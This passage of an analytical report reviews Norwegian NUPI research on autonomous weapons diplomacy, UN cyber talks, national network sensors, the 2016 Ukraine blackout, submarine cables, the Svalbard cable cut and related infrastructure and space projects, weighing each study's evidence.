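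Speeches seldom cite research, so this is only weak evidence that NUPI had no influence. The Foreign Ministry is one of the institute's main funders, and officials can pick up an idea at a seminar without any record of it. Commissioned reports, parliamentary hearings and lists of delegation members would be better places to look for a connection.

The substance of the policy does not suggest a link to NUPI's research either. Reichborn-Kjennerud criticised the usual idea of meaningful human control in his 2020 report, but ministers and diplomats kept using the phrase in 2021 and 2023 without addressing his objections. Søreide's letter mentioned control during both development and use, which resembles Reichborn-Kjennerud's argument that control operates in every phase. But the CCW's eleven guiding principles, which she cited, already covered development, deployment and use.

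PRIO addressed Norwegian policy more directly. Stai and Martins (2021), in *Norway's Policy on Emerging Military Technologies*, summarised PRIO's June 2021 webinar with the European Forum on Armed Drones. They wrote that weak regulation created security risks and operational problems, but also gave Norway an opportunity to step up its arms control diplomacy. This was a more active line than Søreide took that year, and closer to what Norway did from 2023. The change of government in 2021 is a simpler explanation for Norway's later policy than PRIO's influence, and by 2023 many other states were moving in the same direction.

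### The UN talks on cyberspace

NUPI's advice on cyber security is easier to find. States have discussed the subject at the UN since 1998, for many years mainly in a series of small Groups of Governmental Experts that were separate from the weapons talks. In 2015 the experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and recommended eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group ended in 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on how the law applied, particularly the right of self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict.

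*Intergovernmental checkmate on cyber?*, a brief on those two rounds, argued that states still needed a more significant agreement on basic principles. It proposed that small states raise cyber security in the UN Security Council, and that Norway do so during its 2021–2022 term. Norway had its own case to bring, since it had recently attributed a cyber operation against its parliament to Russia. In a newspaper article on the same question, Schia and Erik Kursetgjerde noted that the Council had barely mentioned digital threats, even though most countries ranked them among the century's greatest challenges.

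Norway's four priorities for its Security Council term were peace diplomacy, women's participation, the protection of civilians, and climate and security. Estonia, another small elected member, convened the Council's first formal open debate on cyber security in June 2021. This showed that NUPI was right that a small state could put the subject on the agenda, though Norway did not take the lead. It is less certain what such a debate could achieve. The Council can discuss cyber operations in general, but it is unlikely ever to condemn a Russian one because Russia has a veto.

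A later NUPI paper, *Internet governance and the UN in a multiplex world order era?*, examines the wider contest over who should govern the internet. A "multiplex" world has several overlapping centres of authority, with states, companies and other bodies making rules in different places. States have disagreed at the UN since the 1990s about the rules and where to discuss them. The paper cites negotiations on a cybercrime convention and the 2022 conference of the International Telecommunication Union as cases where Western and authoritarian states openly opposed each other. It also discusses whether countries will increasingly separate their networks and make rules with like-minded allies, so that global forums matter less.

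The UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace have so far not broken down. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of the cyber expert group from 2004, followed by two working groups open to every state. The second group ended in July 2025 with a consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. This is evidence against the stronger version of NUPI's worry, although governments can easily attend a permanent forum in New York and still make the rules that matter to them with their allies. The agreement to create the body also left the legal dispute of 2017 for its members to debate.

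### How diplomats and technical experts divided the work

NUPI's most substantial research on these talks is "Diplomacy in the age of expertise: the case of cyber diplomacy", an article by Lars Gjesvik and Ole Willers of Copenhagen Business School in *International Affairs* (2026). They studied how expertise shapes a field of diplomacy as it emerges and develops. When foreign ministries began dealing with digital technology, nobody had settled whether diplomats or engineers should lead, what they should negotiate, or where.

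Gjesvik and Willers studied the cyber expert group over its history. According to NUPI's *How do diplomats work with technology?*, they interviewed former diplomats, collected interviews that others had given in podcasts, seminars and newspapers, and gathered what documents they could find on the negotiations and agreements. They also mapped the participants' careers and countries, which let them compare changes in the subject under negotiation with changes in who took part.

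Their first finding is that states chose a forum by analogy, because digital technology did not fit any established branch of diplomacy. Russia successfully proposed starting in disarmament bodies. Gjesvik calls this "a strange choice" in many ways, and argues that it still limits how states work with the technology. The general claim in Willers (2026), in *New publication*, is that the way people first frame an issue establishes practices that make it harder to adapt.

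The second finding is that diplomats with a background in disarmament clashed with the technical experts. The two sides found no common language, and the talks stalled. They progressed after the United States put more resources into them and found a way to adapt ideas from Cold War arms control to the technical facts of cyberspace. This led to a new division of labour. Technical specialists kept supplying the knowledge, while diplomats learned enough of it to translate between a growing number of fields and kept control of the negotiations.

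Former diplomats are likely to remember their own work as important, so a finding that they were indispensable calls for a little caution. The career data provide a useful check, and EU Cyber Direct's *A handbook for the practice of cyber diplomacy* offers some outside support. It notes that the first two expert groups often included technical specialists or academics as national representatives. By the 2015–2017 round, leading states had recognised that they needed people with diplomatic and negotiating skills.

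But that round failed. Diplomats who understood the technology could make the disagreement clear to everyone, but this did not remove it. The change in personnel helps explain how cyber diplomacy became a profession, but much less about when states reach agreement, which seems to depend more on what their governments want.

*Cyber-diplomacy* (2024), an article in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy*, covers similar ground using 40 interviews with diplomats and experts who took part as the field emerged. It calls the process "diplomatisation", in which a subject becomes diplomatic work as institutions form around it and people take up positions within them. The study looks inside individual states as well as at the UN, so it is the better source on how foreign ministries organised themselves. Gjesvik and Willers say more about the expert group and its members' backgrounds. The earlier study's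 subtitle calls cyber diplomacy a "transient field", whereas the NUPI work stresses how long early choices last. Both could be right, since a ministry can close its cyber office while the UN forum continues.

### Lessons for AI

Willers says that AI diplomacy is "at the very starting line" and that today's decisions will set its course for decades. Gjesvik warns that small countries like Norway struggle to maintain expertise in many technical fields and easily lose good people to better-paid private jobs, so they will probably have to choose a few niches. He thinks the history of cyber diplomacy shows that small states can have an impact, but that high ambitions more often fail because they lack an organisation to support them.

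The staffing advice applies well to AI. AI companies compete for much the same people, and negotiators on any subject will have trouble if they cannot follow the engineers. *Withering cyber diplomacy?* (2026), a conference paper from June, suggests that foreign ministries may be neglecting cyber diplomacy, just as it matures, because AI and quantum computing now seem more urgent. If so, moving experienced cyber diplomats to AI would be cheaper than training new diplomats, though the new Global Mechanism also needs their experience.

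The claim about early choices is harder to apply to autonomous weapons, which states have discussed in the CCW for twelve years. It may suit the broad debate on governing civilian AI, where states are still deciding which forums to use. The forum has clearly mattered for autonomous weapons, because the CCW's consensus rule let Russia remove the word "negotiate" against the wishes of a majority. In a different forum, Russia could not have blocked a text, though it would still have had the same reasons to object.

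Gjesvik and Willers studied only cyber diplomacy, so they cannot show how it would have developed if it had started outside disarmament. The weapons talks offer a partial comparison. Both processes required consensus, included Russia and the United States, and led to agreement on further talks. The cyber experts also agreed on substantive norms in 2015, but these were voluntary. Most supporters of the weapons talks are asking for much more, because they want binding limits on equipment that armed forces are already buying.

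## Case studies of cyber defence, digital infrastructure and great-power rivalry

The UN norm against damaging another state's critical infrastructure is voluntary, so Norway also monitors its own networks for intruders. Its national warning system, VDI (*Varslingssystem for digital infrastruktur*), consists of state-owned sensors inside companies and organisations that run critical infrastructure. In 2023 the National Security Authority (NSM) handed a new version to the armed forces, at a cost of up to NOK 500 million. Claudia Aanonsen studied the system for CYKNOW, a project on how engineers and strategists come to know digital threats. Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud led the project from 2021 to 2025.

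### Norway's network sensors

Network sensors mainly detect known threats. Analysts record traces of earlier attacks, such as the address that the attacker's software contacts, and the sensor raises an alert if passing traffic matches those records. In NUPI's *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security*, Aanonsen likens this to spotting a familiar face in a crowd. A sensor may also raise an alert when a new device tries to log in or somebody repeatedly enters the wrong password. An intruder with new tools and a stolen password could evade these checks.

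Advocates of machine learning hope to close that gap with software that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it. This can expose an attack nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless activity, such as an accountant logging in from a holiday cabin at midnight. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. If ten of a network's ten million daily events are hostile, a detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand will also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

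In *Operationalising uncertainty* (*Security Dialogue*, 2026), Aanonsen argues that anomaly detection creates new kinds of uncertainty rather than the seamless oversight its promoters often promise, and that people have to interpret what the software flags. The analysts she met sorted alerts largely by experience, and one spoke of trusting a "gut feeling".

She drew on official documents and ten interviews. Four of the interviewees were engineers, two who worked on the system and two who worked for companies that subscribe to it. The others were four civil servants, an NSM official and a cyber security officer from the armed forces. None of the operators felt that automation had reduced or simplified the human work. Because of secrecy, the interviews did not cover the system's exact configuration, so they show how people experience the system but not how many intruders it catches.

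The study therefore does not fully support the title of NUPI's article. Software can give analysts more work and still catch intruders they would otherwise have missed, and a security agency would probably accept the extra work. Better software would also reduce that work. If the hypothetical detector wrongly flagged one event in 10,000, analysts would face 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Aanonsen's criticism of "total security", the hope that a state can monitor everything and never be surprised, is stronger. The Norwegian version of the article, Forskning.no's *Derfor gir ikke KI og automatisering bedre sikkerhet* (2026), carries a label stating that NUPI produced and paid for it, so it is the institute's own account of the research, not independent reporting.

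The interviews had also ended by March 2024. AI agents can now carry out long technical tasks with little supervision and may be able to do some of the sorting that the analysts described as their own, such as reading the logs behind an alert and closing the harmless cases. Attackers can use the same agents, which would give the sensors more to detect. Interviews cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more. A better test would be to give two teams of analysts the same traffic, but only one team agents, and count what each missed.

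Aanonsen also makes the bolder claim that these systems produce threats as well as detect them. When software flags anything unusual, almost anything can become suspicious, and engineers, policymakers and vendors all influence what counts as a threat. That much is true and useful. But *Riskification and the production of threat* (Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen, 2025) goes too far in concluding that the production of insecurity has little to do with real or imagined risk, because a foreign intelligence service copying a ministry's email is a threat whether or not a sensor detects it.

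Their comparison of two systems is more helpful than that conclusion. Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme, starts from assumptions about what a normal or a dangerous person is like. EINSTEIN, the US government's intrusion detection system, looks for irregular behaviour without a fixed profile of an enemy. A critic can therefore challenge a stereotype in Prevent more easily than a statistical deviation in EINSTEIN.

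Aanonsen also coined the term "omniboxing" for what she saw in Norway. The sociologist Bruno Latour called a technology a black box once it worked so smoothly that people stopped asking what went on inside. VDI's operators still ask that question, though they remain committed to total security. This observation is a good one that does not really need a new name, either "omniboxing" or "green boxing", the term that Aanonsen's doctoral thesis, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), uses for a very similar idea, after military camouflage.

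### The 2016 blackout in Ukraine

On the night of 17 December 2016, the Kyiv region lost power for roughly an hour after attackers linked to Russian intelligence used malware against a transmission substation. *Interpreting cyber-energy-security events* (2022) traces how the incident, which did little damage, came to symbolise the vulnerability of power grids everywhere.

Most of the facts came from two private companies, the Slovak firm ESET and the American firm Dragos. On 12 June 2017 each published an analysis of the software, which ESET named Industroyer and Dragos named CrashOverride. Government cyber agencies in the United States, Britain and Germany then relied on their work. The researchers' automated search found 944 texts about the incident, most of which referred back to a handful of reports and articles. Their final collection of 180 texts also covered energy and cyber security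 more broadly.

They identified four interpretations of the blackout. Some commentators saw a race towards disaster, with each attack more sophisticated than the last. Others thought Russia was testing a weapon and hiding better ones, and a third group saw the blackout as a step in a grand Russian strategy. A fourth, calmer group argued that engineers had built the grid to withstand faults and could defend it. The press took up the three alarming interpretations and largely ignored the calm one, although Dragos itself had written that a similar attack would probably cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days.

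In its summary of the study, NUPI stresses the power of private companies and experts, but the findings support this only in part. Security firms seem to have been much better able to raise an alarm than to calm one. ESET and Dragos could establish what had happened because few outsiders could examine the software. But Dragos could not get its reassurance heard, and some specialists were frustrated by what they considered scaremongering.

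The collection consists mostly of English-language texts, so it reveals little about the debate in Ukraine. It also cannot show that any government spent money differently because of the coverage. The researchers chose an incident that had already become famous, so their work does not show how often minor attacks go largely unnoticed. Their view that the alarm was exaggerated is reasonable but not certain, since a small first attack can be a fair warning of a larger one.

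### Submarine cables and the power of states

The American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory of weaponized interdependence in 2019. Networks that carry data or money tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already are. Some states have a hub on their territory and laws that let them give orders to the companies running it. These states can monitor what passes through the hub and cut other countries off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

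The theory explains less about what happens when the companies do not want to help. Lars Gjesvik studied this in the market for transatlantic submarine cables. He attended industry conferences in 2020 and 2021, interviewed 28 industry insiders, independent experts and officials, and compared the cables built in two construction booms.

Telecommunications companies led the first boom in subsea cables, around the turn of the millennium. Many had recently been state-owned and still had close ties to the state. They made money by connecting large cities, so most cables ran between Britain and the United States, and even data travelling from South America to Europe usually passed through American territory. The companies needed landing licences, which could require them to cooperate with intelligence services. One interviewee recalled that after a cable was completed, there were two or three months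 when people had to look away while somebody installed equipment.

Google, Facebook and other large internet companies have driven the second boom, which began around 2010. They want to connect their own data centres and can afford longer routes and choose among countries that compete for their investment. A consortium of 48 telecommunications providers built the older TAT-14 cable, which closed in December 2020 after 19 years. Havfrue had opened a few weeks earlier on a similar route between Denmark and the United States, one of many new cables that the internet companies had helped pay for.

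Routes have therefore spread out while ownership has become more concentrated. Gjesvik concludes that this has significantly limited the authority of states over the main companies, according to NUPI. He gives four reasons:

- The companies can take their investment elsewhere.
- Their interests and values have drifted away from those of their home governments.
- Encryption and alternative routes make a single landing point less useful for surveillance.
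- Governments now have to reach into corporate networks that cross other countries' borders, which foreigners are less likely to accept as legitimate than control at a state's own border.

Gjesvik shows convincingly that the bargaining has changed, but he adds that exploiting the network has become harder, not impossible. The United States has refused licences for cables that would connect directly to China, and it has encouraged other countries to choose suppliers from politically friendly states. Many of his interviewees also worked in the industry, where people have some reason to emphasise their independence from governments. The result is not especially comforting for Norway, because a company that can resist the US government can also resist the Norwegian government, which has much less to bargain with.

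### The Svalbard cable

Svalbard, Norway's Arctic archipelago, depends on two subsea cables that connect Longyearbyen, its main settlement, to the mainland. One failed in January 2022, leaving Svalbard without a backup for 11 days. *The subsea cable cut at Svalbard January 2022* (Schia, Gjesvik and Rødningen, 2023) lists the cause as unknown. If the other cable had also failed, people would have had only limited contact with the mainland through satellite and 2G networks. Air traffic would have suffered, and the SvalSat ground station could not have forwarded the data it receives from satellites.

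Data Center Dynamics' *Svalbard cable damage caused by external influences but probably not intentional* quotes a police lawyer who ruled out natural causes but had found no sign of intent. The damage to the Svalbard cable readily aroused suspicion because another Norwegian cable had been damaged shortly before. In November 2021, researchers reported that about 4 km of cable had disappeared from an ocean observatory off northern Norway, according to The Barents Observer's *'Human activity' behind Svalbard cable disruption*. That cable also collected intelligence for the armed forces. Two unexplained incidents in a few months justify an investigation, but they are not evidence of a campaign.

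Svalbard stayed connected throughout because it had a spare cable. In the same month, a volcanic eruption cut all of Tonga's international communications, and another NUPI brief describes how foreign air forces had to fly over the islands to assess the damage. Svalbard's cables also belong to Space Norway, a state-owned company, so the government had little of the difficulty that comes with controlling powerful private owners. State ownership gave the government authority over the broken cable but did not protect it from whatever caused the damage.

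### Chips, cloud services and AI models

Whether Gjesvik's finding extends to AI depends on the part of the industry. NUPI's closest work concerns cloud services. The research profile *Lars Gjesvik* outlines planned case studies of Norway, Sweden, Estonia and the Netherlands, which would map where the data behind essential digital services travels and compare the result with what politicians assume. The researchers expected digitalisation to increase both interdependence and mistrust between states. Almost any result could fit this hypothesis unless they specify when each effect should appear.

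Gjesvik's four reasons can still serve as a rough test, and they apply fairly well to cloud services because some of the companies that finance cables also own much of the cloud. A cloud company can encrypt data and choose where to build, but its home government can pass laws that cover data stored abroad.

Advanced chips differ from cables because they are physical goods from a small number of suppliers. A government can stop a shipment at the border, and a manufacturer cannot move a chip factory as easily as a cable owner can choose another landing site. The older theory of chokepoints probably explains chips better than the cable study does.

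A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer, and its government may be able to order it to do so. Nobody can take back a model that users have already downloaded. A Norwegian agency worried about dependence would therefore have reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even a weaker one, much as Svalbard keeps a second cable. The agency would still need chips to run it.

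The European Union has another kind of power because it can decide which products companies may sell in its market. For her thesis, Aanonsen read the rules of an EU scheme for certifying the security of digital products, in which assessors score how difficult a product is to attack. She found that experts negotiate the thresholds behind these scores, that the results favour some vendors, and that the EU gains influence abroad when foreign firms adapt. According to NUPI's *Cyber security, knowledge and practices (CYKNOW)*, a brief from the project recommends keeping standards open to challenge, ensuring strong oversight of certification, and involving more than a narrow group of technical experts. The scheme's rules are good evidence of how experts define a secure product, but finding out whether certified products suffer fewer successful attacks would require data on those attacks.

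### Interference in elections

NUPI's "Hacking democracy" compares how Norway, Finland and Britain respond to digital interference in politics. It treats election security as one part of a wider problem, because false information and campaigns that inflame existing divisions can also do harm between elections. Comparing the three countries can reveal measures that one government uses and another has overlooked. It is much harder to tell from the comparison which measures work, since the countries differ in language, media and size, and nobody knows how much interference each would have suffered without its measures.

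Schia led an expert group on AI and elections, which gave NUPI a more direct way to influence policy than a journal article does, but this does not show that the group's advice was adopted. A law, budget or instruction that followed a particular recommendation would be evidence of influence, and stronger evidence if officials had not already planned the change.

### NATO, Russia and deterrence

NATO's members pledged in 2016 to strengthen their own cyber defences. A completed NUPI project, "Upholding the NATO cyber pledge", examined whether and how deterrence works in cyberspace. A state can try to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, or by making its systems so resilient that the attack achieves little. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which the Norwegian police could not establish in the Svalbard case. Resilience does not, since a spare cable keeps the connection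 running regardless of who cut the first one. Governments do sometimes identify attackers, so retaliation still has some use, but the difficulty of doing so is a good reason for a small state to spend on resilience first.

NUPI's research on the Stuxnet worm also bears on deterrence. A Norwegian-language chapter from CYKNOW argued that the operation against Iran changed how states understand and use cyber capabilities. Its examples suggested that such operations can supplement diplomacy and military force, and sometimes replace force. In a later article, Aanonsen put more weight on perceptions, arguing that the exceptional story of Stuxnet still shapes American and Western policy, which rests on an imagined usefulness of cyber operations.

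If she is right, the threat of a retaliatory cyber attack may deter less than governments hope. However, she reviewed what scholars and policymakers had written and did not compare the results of many operations. She later regretted treating Stuxnet only as a subject of discussion and paying too little attention to the technology and routines involved.

NUPI's work on great-power rivalry deals more with the war in Ukraine than with technology. A report from its project *Norwegian Security Policy*, which the Ministry of Defence funds from 2025 to 2027, compares what Europe would pay for extra defence if Russia prevailed with what it would cost to help Ukraine hold out and regain some ground. The report forecasts no breakthrough from President Trump's attempts at negotiation and describes a war of attrition as more likely. The two scenarios help a government compare costs, but other outcomes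 are possible.

A newer report, prepared by a Ukrainian security centre with NUPI and a Swedish institute, covers the eight Nordic and Baltic states. It cites a tracker that lists over 450 incidents with established Russian involvement across the Euro-Atlantic area from 2022 to October 2026. All eight states have signed ten-year security agreements with Ukraine, but practical cooperation has been slow, and a Ukrainian company's planned rocket-fuel plant in Denmark has slipped to 2027. The incident count depends heavily on what the compilers accept as proof. It should exclude cases like Svalbard, where the cause is unknown, so the true number of Russian operations could well be higher.

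### Infrastructure and space

Two projects that began in 2026 take up questions the cable research raised for Norway. INFRAPOL, funded by the Research Council until the end of 2029, will study how geopolitical rivalry affects the way Norway protects and governs ports, data centres, subsea cables and pipelines. NUPI's *INFRAPOLITICS* lists Nord University as the scientific partner, along with three northern ports, the data-centre industry, the civil protection directorate and the armed forces' joint headquarters. These partners can give researchers access that Gjesvik had to seek through conferences and interviews. But they also own or supervise the infrastructure, so they may not welcome a finding that they protect it badly.

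NUPI's funding announcement listed Gassco, which operates Norway's gas pipelines, as a partner, but the project page does not. If Gassco has left, the research on pipelines will be harder. INFRAPOL still has to develop its framework and has no findings yet.

Schia leads the other project, on Norway's position in space, which the Ministry of Defence is funding until 2028. It has published one brief, on cooperation with Germany. Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited Andøya Spaceport in northern Norway in March 2026, and the two countries want to work together on surveillance from space, secure satellite communication and launches. According to NUPI's *Norway and Space*, Germany brings industrial scale, while Norway brings specialised expertise and a location in the far north. The brief argues that the partnership could make Norway a leading Arctic space nation if Norway keeps investing and deals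 successfully with the EU's rules for non-members.

That forecast is sensibly qualified and mainly concerns the opportunities. The project is also meant to examine how the same facilities expose Norway to attack. SvalSat would be a good first case, because it depends on two cables to send its data to the mainland.
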